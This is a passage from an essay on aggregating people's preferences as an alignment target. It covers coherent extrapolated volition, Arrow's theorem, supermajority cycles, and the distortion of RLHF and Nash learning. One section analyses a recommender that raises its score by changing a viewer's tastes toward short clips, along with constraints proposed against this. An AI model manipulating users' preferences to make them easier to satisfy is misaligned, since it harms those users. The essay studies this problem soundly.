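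Harsanyi wanted his social sum to use what he called true preferences, which are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes actual, informed and spurious preferences. Ng considers it uncontroversial that informed preferences should sometimes override actual ones, citing the wide support for fluoridating water and banning hard drugs.

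Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that Harsanyi builds on the theory of choice under uncertainty but then sets aside choices that seem rash or overexcited. Heath calls this inconsistent and "potentially hostile to liberty and individual freedom". The charge of inconsistency seems too strong, because one can use lotteries to measure preferences and still regard some choices as mistakes. The worry about liberty is more serious, since whoever corrects people's preferences can overrule what they say they want.

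Yudkowsky shares some of this worry. He thinks a human helper shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to after hearing the explanation. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky nevertheless proposes that an AI should go much further, because he thinks an AI and a human helper need different precautions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

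Yudkowsky's proposal applies this idealisation to everybody. The AI would work out what people would want if they were better informed and closer to the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky describes three ways the modelling can become unreliable: "spread" is uncertainty about what a person would come to want, "muddle" is contradiction among her wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

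Yudkowsky measures agreement by how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as by how many people share them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to model, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

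This describes some features of a social welfare function without supplying one. If influence were numbers multiplied by strength, the 10 per cent would win once their preference was more than six times as strong. Yudkowsky doesn't give that rule or any other, nor a unit for comparing how strongly different people feel. Within two days of writing the essay, he also demoted his rules about agreement to optional additions. The AI's first task would be to find out what procedure humanity would want in place of the original one. But people may disagree about the procedure too, so the AI would need a way to combine their views before it could find out which procedure they want.

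Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, proposes that the AI do what existing people would want, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. Restricting the AI to such points makes aggregation easier where people agree, but it doesn't rank the options they disagree about.

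### The will of humanity

Konya and colleagues start from what people want now. A person's will, in their account, is her final considered judgement about possible futures, the one that determines her voluntary actions. The will of humanity is the set of all these individual wills. They represent it as a table with a row for each person i and a column for each item j, such as a statement, a value or a vision of a city. The entry wᵢⱼ records how well the item fits the person's will. If mⱼₖ is how well item j fits a possible future k, then future k scores

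wᵢ₁m₁ₖ + wᵢ₂m₂ₖ + wᵢ₃m₃ₖ + …

for person i. In the terms of the definition, this gives each person a utility function but leaves out W. Konya and colleagues say openly that they take no position on the right way to combine the rows.

Even the individual scores depend on who writes the list of items. Suppose a woman gives cheap energy 3 and clean air 2. A future with only cheap energy scores 3 for her, and one with only clean air scores 2. If somebody adds an item that nearly duplicates clean air, and she gives it 2 as well, the clean-air future scores 4 and overtakes the other, although her preferences have not changed.

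Nobody could fill in the whole table either. Konya and colleagues imagine that each human contributes one item and then spends a whole year rating items without a break, at ten seconds each. Humanity would complete about 0.04 per cent of the entries. An AI would have to predict nearly all the rest, so a system that followed the will of humanity would mostly rely on its own estimates of how people would rate the items.

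### When people want others to suffer

Neither proposal guarantees that people's wishes will be kind. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation brings out the best in human nature, but says he isn't sure. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, assumes that a system knows exactly what everyone wants, then asks what happens if some people want to hurt others.

In his first case, 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if a powerful AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires them to select any option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote. The majority's favourite wins every such vote by 51 to 49, so these rules must select it, however little the majority cares about it.

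A sum of utilities takes strength into account. If each member of the majority gains g and each member of the minority loses l, the sum favours the cruelty only if

51g > 49l,

so each member of the majority would have to gain at least 96 per cent as much as each victim loses. With g = 1 and l = 100, the total is 51 − 4,900 = −4,849, and the system refuses. The protection is much weaker when there are few victims, just as a large enough television audience could outweigh Jones's pain. A harm floor could rule this out, but the sum alone doesn't.

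Cederborg observes that majority rule is less dangerous in ordinary politics, because oppressing 49 per cent of a country could start a civil war and a majority that barely cares won't risk one. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk. This is a fair warning against using the same voting rules for AI, though it applies only to a system strong enough to overcome all resistance.

The sum also depends on how the designer puts people on a common scale. Cederborg considers rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. Suppose Bob gives one option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. With N options, rescaling his variance to 1 makes the gap between his favourite and the rest about √N. Someone who gives half the options 1 and the other half 0 ends up with a gap of only 2. If everyone else is like that, and they all like the same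 alternative and dislike Bob's favourite, Bob can outvote nearly 500 people when there are a million options, and eight billion when there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Cederborg points out that the options include every possible design for a successor AI, so there would be far more than that.

A later version of coherent extrapolated volition handles the 51 per cent majority better. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote. Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, explains that no such draw takes place. But the majority must bargain as if it had a 49 per cent chance of losing, so it soon gives up a cruelty that it hardly values.

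The random draw also gives delegates more bargaining power the more harm they want to do. Suppose there are 100 delegates, each with one chance in 100 of getting their way if talks fail, and Bill wants everyone else to suffer. If his plan would harm each of them by 1,000 units, the risk is an average loss of 10 units each, and they would concede almost that much to stop him from voting for it. If his plan would harm them by only 100 units each, they would concede at most 1. Cederborg argues that allowing only proposals that make nobody worse off doesn't work either, because among billions of people every possible action, including doing nothing, makes things worse for someone.

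Cederborg concludes that the whole idea of an AI that does what a group wants is flawed. In his view, each person needs meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts, and such a system can't give her that. His cases show that several plausible ways of combining preferences fail badly, but not that every way fails once a designer adds rights or floors, or leaves some preferences out. He could reply that the system then no longer simply does what the group wants, which seems right.

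### Leaving out antisocial preferences

Harsanyi proposed excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social sum, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian obligations rest on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded. In Cederborg's case, this makes g equal to 0, so hurting the minority is a loss however large the majority is.

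Ng's rule would not go quite so far. It excludes malice that goes beyond a person's own welfare, but if a sadist is happier when others suffer, that happiness is part of his welfare and would seem to count.

Excluding malicious preferences can conflict with a premise of Harsanyi's own theorem. Suppose a policy directly lowers Rosa's and Karl's utility by 1 each, but each gains 2 from enjoying the other's loss. Both prefer the policy, and the theorem's third premise, in its stronger form, requires society to prefer it too. If their malice is excluded, the policy scores −2 and society rejects it. That is probably the right result, but it means the social ranking no longer follows what everybody actually prefers.

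Someone also has to decide which preferences are antisocial. A murder victim's family may want the killer punished out of a belief in justice, hatred of him, or both. A poor man's wish that the rich had less could come from envy or a belief in equality. Harsanyi admitted that there was still no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Without one, a developer who decides which preferences to exclude puts some of her own values into a definition that was meant to contain only the population's. Konya and colleagues exclude none at the start, calling it "ethically dubious" to leave out part of a person's will when defining what the most powerful systems should follow. That avoids giving the developer this power, but it leaves Bill's wishes in the table.

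### Preferences that the system changes

The discussion so far has assumed that people's preferences stay fixed while the system tries to satisfy them. A system that can change people's preferences can also raise its score by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose a recommender can show a viewer documentaries, show her short clips, or do nothing, and that watching clips regularly would change her tastes.

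| Policy | By her tastes at the start | By the tastes that clips would give her |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 8 | 2 |
| Clips | 4 | 9 |
| Nothing | 5 | 3 |

If documentaries don't change her tastes and the system scores each policy by the tastes she ends up with, documentaries score 8 and clips score 9, so the system shows her clips. By the tastes she started with, clips are the worst choice available. The formula can't be applied until somebody specifies which of her utility functions to use.

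Experiments suggest that online systems influence people on a large scale. Kanwal and Tran cite one on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher well-being. These results make it hard to treat preferences as something that online systems only measure, though neither experiment shows a system changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

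Kanwal and Tran summarise work by Carroll and colleagues that treats a person's preferences as something the AI's actions can change. On this analysis, common training methods already favour preferences from different moments. Imitation learning relies on the preferences people had early on, recommender systems on immediate engagement, and RLHF on judgements people make after interacting with the system.

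Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious criterion, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences under consideration. In the table, clips fail because they score 4 by the viewer's original tastes, while inaction scores 5. Documentaries score 2 by her altered tastes, while inaction scores 3, so only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran expect the criterion to recommend inaction in many real cases too, because inaction always satisfies it.

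In its simplest form, the approach of Konya and colleagues judges all future states by people's present will, so a plan gains nothing from changing what people will want later. But a plan also gets no credit for satisfying preferences that people later acquire by learning or growing up, unless they already want those future preferences to count.

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal accepts that AI will influence people and tries to limit how. The system would seek to improve a person's well-being over time, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

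1. Her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values should not come into too much conflict.
2. Looking back at the end, she should not reject the path she took.
3. Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
4. Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

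The second constraint can't prevent manipulation by itself, because a viewer who has come to love clips will approve of having watched them. Most of the protection has to come from the third constraint, which limits how far her expected preferences under the system can be from those under the baseline, both at each moment and in total over time.

Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each moment to slow change down, but as written it restricts how far she is from the baseline rather than how fast she changes. If the baseline would leave her at 5 on a political scale from 0 to 10 and the limit is 2, the system may move her to 7 in one step and to 3 in the next. The constraint also misses some large effects because it uses expected preferences. A policy that is equally likely to push her to 0 or to 10 leaves the expected value at 5, so the measured influence is zero even though she is certain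 to become an extremist.

The baseline is again open to choice. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some uses, while a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since a system may need to change those preferences to help that person. They leave the harder case of many users for later work. When people influence one another, a system that changes one person's preferences can also change the preferences of people who never use it. The population's utility functions then depend on the policy they are used to evaluate.

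## Whether a population has one ordering to align with

Suppose a designer has decided whose preferences count and which of those preferences to use, and nothing the system does will change them. Korinek and Balwit's ideal also requires a social ranking of every pair of options. The group may not have a consistent ranking, even if each person does.

Imagine that a town of three residents has a grant for an arts centre (A), a bus line (B) or a clinic (C), and asks an AI system to build whichever its residents prefer.

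| Resident | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Whichever option the system builds, there is another that two of the three residents prefer. The majority's preferences are circular, like those of the stamp collector in the money pump, although no individual resident's are.

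Voting in stages only hides the problem, and it lets whoever sets the order of the votes pick the result. If the town first votes on A against B, A wins but then loses to C, so C is the final winner. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C against A, the final winner is B.

If each resident is equally likely to hold any of the six possible strict rankings, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 5.6 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice explains that this chance rises with the number of people and options, but that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer. Some kinds of agreement rule out cycles. If the residents were voting on the size of a clinic, and each had a favourite size and liked other sizes less the further they were from it, majority voting among an odd number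 of people would always produce an ordering. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite would come top. An arts centre, a bus line and a clinic don't lie on such a scale, and neither do most of the responses that a language model could give.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow looked for a better rule than majority voting. A rule here is any method that takes everybody's rankings and returns a social preference between each pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

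1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Social ordering.** The social preferences are always complete and transitive.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If everybody strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social preference between x and y stays the same as long as each person's preference between x and y does, whatever happens to their views of other options.
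5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is nobody whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five. Majority voting fails only the second.

Most familiar voting methods fail the fourth instead. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. With a fourth project, D, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. If Ana ranks the projects A, B, C, D while Ben and Chloe both rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. If Ana moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed which of A and B they prefer. Ana could also misreport her ranking in this way to get her favourite built.

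Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and complete freedom to assign rewards, a fitted Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. RLHF therefore always produces a complete ranking, but it gives up independence. In the original town, A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and one third of those with C, for an average of one half. B and C also average one half, so the fitted model gives all three projects the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one. Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, works directly with pairwise preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects it to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that would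 choose each of the three projects with equal probability.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use nothing but people's rankings and must work for every combination of them. A particular population may still have an ordering, as it does when everyone agrees, and the Borda count produces a coherent ordering without a dictator. Some writers on alignment overstate the theorem. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) says it means that nobody can coherently define what is best for society without giving up fairness, consistency or the absence of a dictator. Korinek and Balwit say that every aggregation method except dictatorship fails, which leaves out the theorem's other conditions.

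Arrow's theorem still threatens the assumption that social preferences are complete. Arrow was looking for a rule that someone could choose before knowing what people prefer, and AI developers are in the same position because they design a training procedure before collecting the data. If their procedure uses only rankings and never makes one person a dictator, some set of preferences will make it produce a cycle, fail to rank some options against each other, override a unanimous preference or let irrelevant options affect the result. The economist Ian Little objected that when tastes change, society may adopt a new ordering that has no particular relation to the old one. This is a reasonable objection to the independence condition, but it also means that society's ordering depends on the rule the designer picks, and equally defensible rules can give different orderings.

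### Escaping the theorem with utilities

The main reply to Arrow is that the aggregation rules he considers use too little information. A ranking shows that Ana prefers A to B but not by how much. Suppose we can measure the residents' utilities on a common scale. The figures below match their original rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Chloe | 2 | 0 | 10 |
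| Sum | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The sum ranks C first, then B, then A, with no cycle. A majority still prefers B to C, but Ana and Ben would gain only 6 between them from switching from C to B, while Chloe would lose 10. Adding utilities satisfies the counterparts of all five of Arrow's conditions.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities if nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. Tripling Ana's figures, for example, leaves her preferences unchanged but makes the sums 32, 25 and 19, which reverses the ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the town needs some way to compare people's levels of welfare, their gains and losses, or who is above and below a shared zero point.

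Grades are a less demanding way to provide such information. If people call each option excellent, good, acceptable or poor, a rule can rank the options by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this rule satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem doesn't cover it. But people have to mean much the same thing by "good". If their thresholds for the grades can differ widely, an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies.

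Developers mostly collect choices between pairs of responses, which don't directly show how strongly anyone feels. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, suggest gathering information about the strength of preferences as a by-product of asking for them. That could help measure each person's preferences on their own scale, but somebody would still have to decide how to compare different people's scales. Setting everyone's best option at 1 would treat a person who is happy with cheap food the same as one who is satisfied only by caviar, which is not obviously fair.

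A common scale for comparing people's preferences is therefore easier to find in some settings than in others. Hospitals that agree to count years of healthy life have a shared unit, even if people dispute it. A chatbot that answers political questions for people who disagree has no such unit, so its developer can get a complete ranking only by choosing a scale for them.

### Alignment with a partial ordering

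Korinek and Balwit accept that their ideal is generally unattainable and offer a weaker definition for practical use. People who can't agree on a full ranking may still agree on parts of it. These shared preferences form a partial ordering, and a system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ordering.

Suppose the residents change their minds. All three now put A first, but Ana and Chloe prefer B to C, while Ben prefers C to B. The preferences they all share rank A above both B and C but leave B and C unranked against each other. If all three projects are possible, the system must build A. If A, the arts centre, is no longer possible, the system may build either of the others. It could toss a coin, hold a vote or pick whichever suits its operator without contradicting anything the residents agree on.

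Korinek and Balwit distinguish two reasons why society may have no ranking. Sometimes people agree to leave the choice to the operator, as they do when firms design products. In other cases the conflict is unresolved, any choice will be contentious, and governance has to settle what society prefers. Their definition treats a system the same way in both cases, so Mark's recommender would count as socially aligned as long as society remained divided over whether the engagement was worth the polarisation.

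Being unranked is different from being tied. Let B+ be the bus line with free shelters, which everyone prefers to B. Suppose the residents disagree about B+ and C just as they do about B and C. If B and C were tied, B+ would have to rank above C, but B+ and C are also unranked. A system that makes several decisions in a row could therefore drop B+ in favour of C and later drop C in favour of B. Each step is between unranked options, yet the town ends up with a project that everybody thinks is worse than the original plan. To avoid this, the system has to compare each new option with those it has already given up, as well as with its current plan.

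If agreement means unanimity, a population may agree on very little. If people ranked options independently and at random, three people would agree on how to rank a given pair one time in four, and ten people one time in 512. Adding a person can remove a unanimous ranking but never create one. Korinek and Balwit's observation that larger groups agree on less therefore follows logically under unanimity, and describes a likely tendency under looser standards.

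The definition therefore requires less of a system the more people it affects, which is awkward because the mistakes of a widely used system can do far more damage. Ten colleagues may share many preferences that their scheduling tool has to respect, while a model with hundreds of millions of users has to respect only the few that its users share. Requiring the model to satisfy each smaller group as well would not always help. If everyone in each of two neighboring valleys wants a waste plant built in the other valley, no site satisfies both groups.

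Unanimity can be so permissive that a system serving only its operator counts as socially aligned. For example, if a system divides £1 million among 100 people, including its operator, and each person wants as much as possible for themselves, any division that spends the whole sum is socially aligned. This includes giving everything to the operator, because every alternative would leave the operator worse off.

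### Near-universal agreement

Korinek and Balwit suggest relaxing the standard to something like near-universal agreement. Society would then count as preferring to save lives or to avoid discriminating against minorities even if a few people disagreed. This deals with the greedy operator, because 99 of the 100 people would prefer an equal division.

Unfortunately, it also rules out the equal division. However the £1 million is divided, taking the share of one person who receives money and splitting it among the other 99 produces a division that all 99 prefer. Every possible division therefore contradicts a social preference if the agreement of 99 per cent is enough to establish one. Requiring unanimity instead would mean that no division of the full sum contradicts a social preference.

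The difficulty can arise with as few as three options. Suppose 100 people have these rankings:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 80 | A, B, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |

Suppose that in a population of 100, ninety people prefer A to B and ninety prefer B to C, but only eighty prefer A to C. If society counts as preferring one option to another only when at least 90 per cent of people do, it prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. This preference relation is not transitive, so it is not a partial ordering. If only A and C are available, the system may choose C even though 80 per cent of the population prefer A.

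A designer could repair this by inferring that A ranks above C. But each further link in such a chain can lose another 10 per cent of the population. After ten links, nobody may prefer the first option to the last.

With enough options, majority preferences can also form a cycle even when nearly everyone agrees on each comparison in it. Take ten options and ten equal groups of people. The first group ranks the options from 1 to 10, the second ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3, and so on. Each option then beats the next by 90 per cent to 10, and option 10 beats option 1 by the same margin. *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* (MacIver, 2017) uses rotated rankings like these to show that no fixed supermajority threshold short of unanimity prevents cycles in general.

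One can work out the threshold that does prevent them. A person with a transitive ranking must disagree with at least one link in any cycle. In a cycle of m options, the shares of people who disagree with each link therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one link is opposed by 1/m of the population or more. A cycle among m options is impossible if a social preference requires a share of the population greater than

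(m − 1)/m.

The share must exceed two thirds for three options, 90 per cent for ten, and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, derive from earlier work by Greenberg that exactly the same condition also guarantees an unbeaten option, whatever people's rankings are. Only unanimity meets this condition once there are at least as many options as people, and a language model has far more possible responses than there are people in the world.

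A more sophisticated rule based on rankings would not avoid the problem. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, drops the requirement that social preferences be complete but keeps transitivity and Arrow's conditions on the domain, unanimity and independence. He proves that some group must then exist whose unanimous preferences society follows, and that society leaves a pair unranked whenever two members of the group have opposite preferences on it. If the rule treats everybody alike, the group must be the whole population, so a pair goes unranked even if only one person's preference is opposite to everyone else's.

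Requiring only that there be no cycles, instead of full transitivity, helps only to a limited extent. Blair and Pollak (1982) show in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* that when options outnumber people, somebody must still be able to veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. Letting people leave gaps in their own rankings does not necessarily help either, since *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* extends Arrow's result to incomplete orders under certain conditions.

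These are worst cases, and a cycle with 90 per cent support for every link requires an unusual pattern of preferences. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, analyses a probabilistic model in which cycles become rare at any threshold above one half, "but for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". In that model, a high threshold usually avoids cycles because it leaves most pairs unranked. Developers who required near-universal agreement would probably get no ranking far more often than they got a cycle.

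When the relaxed standard does give guidance, it shares the weakness that Cederborg found in majority voting. If 90 per cent of people wanted to discriminate against the other 10 per cent, a system that refused to help would count as misaligned. Rights could protect the minority, but Sen proved that giving just two people one protected choice each can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences.

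### Combining the two definitions

A complete ranking orders every pair of options, but some of those orderings depend on how the designer compared one person's utility with another's. The unanimous ordering needs no such comparison, but it ignores how much each person gains or loses. If a project would give 99 people 10 units each and cost one person 0.01, the unanimous ordering doesn't rank it against doing nothing. Rodemann and colleagues similarly argue that keeping only the unanimous part of people's rankings discards a lot of information when those rankings come from underlying scores.

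With a fixed population, a weighted sum that gives everyone a positive weight never contradicts a unanimous preference. A system that maximises this sum is therefore also aligned in the weaker sense, based on unanimity, and different weights can give different answers only where people disagree. One possible compromise is to allow a range of weights and rank one option above another only if every set of weights in the range does so. Each set of weights gives a complete ordering, and the rankings they all share are always transitive. The result is a complete ordering if the range contains only one set of weights, and the unanimous ordering if it contains every set of positive weights.

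In the £1 million example, suppose each person's utility is the square root of the money they receive, counted in units of £10,000. Moving from the greedy division to the equal one takes the operator from 10 to 1 and everybody else from 0 to 1. If all weights must lie between 1/2 and 2, the case most favourable to the operator is

(99 × 1/2) − (9 × 2) = 31.5,

which is still positive, so the equal division ranks higher whatever the weights. Requiring agreement among weights seems more promising than requiring 90 per cent of people to agree, because it takes account of how much each person stands to gain or lose and can't produce a cycle.

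The population, or somebody acting for it, still has to choose a range, and that range leaves some decisions open. If Karl and Rosa start from the equal division, moving £5,000 from him to her would lower his utility by about 0.29 and raise hers by about 0.22. The transfer would increase the weighted total under some weights in the range but reduce it under others, so the system would have to decide on some other basis.

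## Measuring how far a trained system falls from the ideal

Once somebody has chosen a population, a set of weights and a common scale, the definition identifies a best policy, and one can ask how far a real training method falls short of it. This works even if no developer could ever reach the best policy. Gölz and colleagues measure the shortfall as a ratio of average utilities, with every utility between 0 and 1:

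highest average utility of any permitted policy ÷ average utility of the policy the method produces.

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible user preferences and starting models. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best permitted policy, while a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case it delivers half the utility of that policy. The definition assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out errors from small samples.

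*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper on voting rules that use only people's rankings. Even when each voter's utilities add up to 1, the distortion of the best such rule grows with the square root of the number of options. That would be bleak for language models, which can give an enormous number of responses to any prompt.

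Gölz and colleagues get bounds that don't depend on the number of responses by assuming that people choose noisily. Each user follows her own Bradley-Terry model, with β times the gap between her utilities for two responses in place of the gap in reward. This β describes how reliably users pick what they prefer, and is unrelated to the β that sets how far RLHF may move a model. A user who picks y 95 per cent of the time probably cares more about the difference than one who picks it 55 per cent of the time, so noisy choices, unlike rankings, carry some information about the strength of preferences.

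### Why the comparison uses the same limit

Both averages in the ratio come from policies within the same fixed distance of the pre-trained model. In the earlier example of such a limit, the pre-trained model averaged 0.26, the best permitted policy 0.5 and the best response 0.8. A method that reaches 0.5 does as well as the limit allows, so its ratio is 1. If it were compared with the unrestricted best of 0.8, the ratio would be 1.6 because of the developer's limit rather than any fault in the method.

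Under the fixed limit, a method that leaves the pre-trained model unchanged gets 0.5/0.26, or about 1.9. If each method were instead compared only with policies that stay as close to the pre-trained model as its own output does, this method would be compared only with itself and would get a perfect 1.

Developers usually penalise distance instead of capping it. Gölz and colleagues prove that any policy trained with a penalty is also optimal under a cap equal to its final distance, so their guarantees for capped training also apply to penalised training.

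### A population whose choices are all ties

Suppose β = 5, and about 2.5 per cent of users value one response, a, at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 97.5 per cent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When a competes with another response, its devotees pick it 99.3 per cent of the time and the other users pick it 48.8 per cent of the time, so it wins

(0.0247 × 0.993) + (0.9753 × 0.4875) ≈ 0.50

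of its contests. Contests between two of the other responses are ties as well, because every user values them equally. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.0247 and each of the others only 0.0098, so a is about 2.5 times as good.

The tie comes from the S-shape of the curve. A devotee's preference for a is 100 times as strong as anyone else's preference against it. But her choices raise a's win rate only 39 times as much as another user's choices lower it, because she already picks a 99.3 per cent of the time and a stronger preference could barely increase that. About 39 mild opponents therefore cancel one devotee. Those 39 people together lose 0.39 from getting a, while the devotee gains 1.

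With one comparison from each user, the data would look the same whichever response had the devotees, so no method can do better than picking at random. If there are 100 responses, the chance of picking response a is 1 in 100, and the ratio stays at about 2.5. Halpern and colleagues note that the underlying problem arises even with a single prompt and two responses. Unless the curve that turns utility gaps into choices is a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in which response has the higher average utility.

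Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The ratio in the example approaches this value as the number of responses grows and the majority's 0.01 shrinks towards 0. The last column of the table gives the most that RLHF can lose when distance is unlimited.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a distance limit |
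|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable users make the problem worse. When β is large, people almost always pick what they prefer, so their choices show little more than a ranking. A small β makes the curve nearly straight over the whole range of possible gaps, so win rates closely track average differences in utility. However, estimating win rates accurately enough takes more comparisons when users are noisy.

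If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider this a reasonable guarantee for a worst case. The loss is still large for a system described as aligned, because the system could deliver only 43 per cent of the achievable utility even if its developer collected unlimited data and made no mistakes.

### Why RLHF selects the Borda winner

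Halpern and colleagues derive the Borda ranking described earlier from a simple property of a reward model that has unlimited data and complete freedom to set each reward. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for a response y, averaged over the responses z it might meet, equals its actual win rate:

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = share of its comparisons that y wins.

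The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. With no limit on distance, the last stage of training puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reaches the same result. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

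A Borda score depends on which responses the developer puts up for comparison. Suppose 100 annotators have these rankings of three responses, and always pick the one they prefer:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | X, Y, Z |
| 35 | Y, Z, X |
| 10 | Z, X, Y |
| 5 | Y, X, Z |

Annotators prefer response X to Y by 60 to 40 and X to Z by 55 to 45, while they prefer Y to Z by 90 to 10. If each response is equally likely to be drawn, and a response drawn against itself counts as half a win, X has a Borda score of 0.55 and Y has 0.60. RLHF therefore selects Y, although majorities prefer X to both of the others. If the annotators' preferences stay the same but Z makes up only a tenth of the responses drawn, with X and Y sharing the rest equally, X still scores 0.55 but Y drops to about 0.50, so RLHF selects X.

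This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If the developer samples Z in ten different wordings, Y gets credit for beating all ten. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as neighbours.

We can't tell from the rankings whether X or Y has the higher average utility, so neither choice is clearly the mistake. But Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda rule has a worse guarantee than the best possible method at every level of noise. At β = 5, their formulas put the Borda rule's worst case between 3.5 and 6.4.

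Real training departs further from this simple picture in two ways. First, developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair, so the fitted model ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and would select X. Second, real reward models score every response to every prompt with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can give y a lower score than y′ even when every annotator prefers y to y′. No sensible welfare function would rank y below y′ in that case, and more data from the same annotators would not correct the model's ranking.

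### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Pairwise choices can also define a game in which two players each submit a policy. A computer draws one response from each policy and shows both to a random user, and the player whose response she picks wins. Since the rules are the same for both players, neither can have an advantage if both play as well as possible. So at least one policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every permitted opponent.

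When such a policy can use any distribution over the responses, it is a maximal lottery. For the 100 annotators, it always gives X, however often Z appears in the data. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to language models and keeps both players within the distance limit. In practice, the developer trains the model against earlier versions of itself. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes the resulting property as a win rate of one half against any other model that gives a single response.

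Winning half of all contests doesn't sound like a guarantee about average utility, but Gölz and colleagues connect the two with a short argument. Take β = 5 again. For any user and any responses x and y,

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25u(x) − 0.493u(y).

The number 1.25 is the slope of the S-curve at its steepest point, where the gap in utility is zero. The number 0.493 is the curve's average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Now let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the best permitted policy, and average over users and responses. The left-hand side can't be negative, because the NLHF policy wins at least half of its contests with the best one. So

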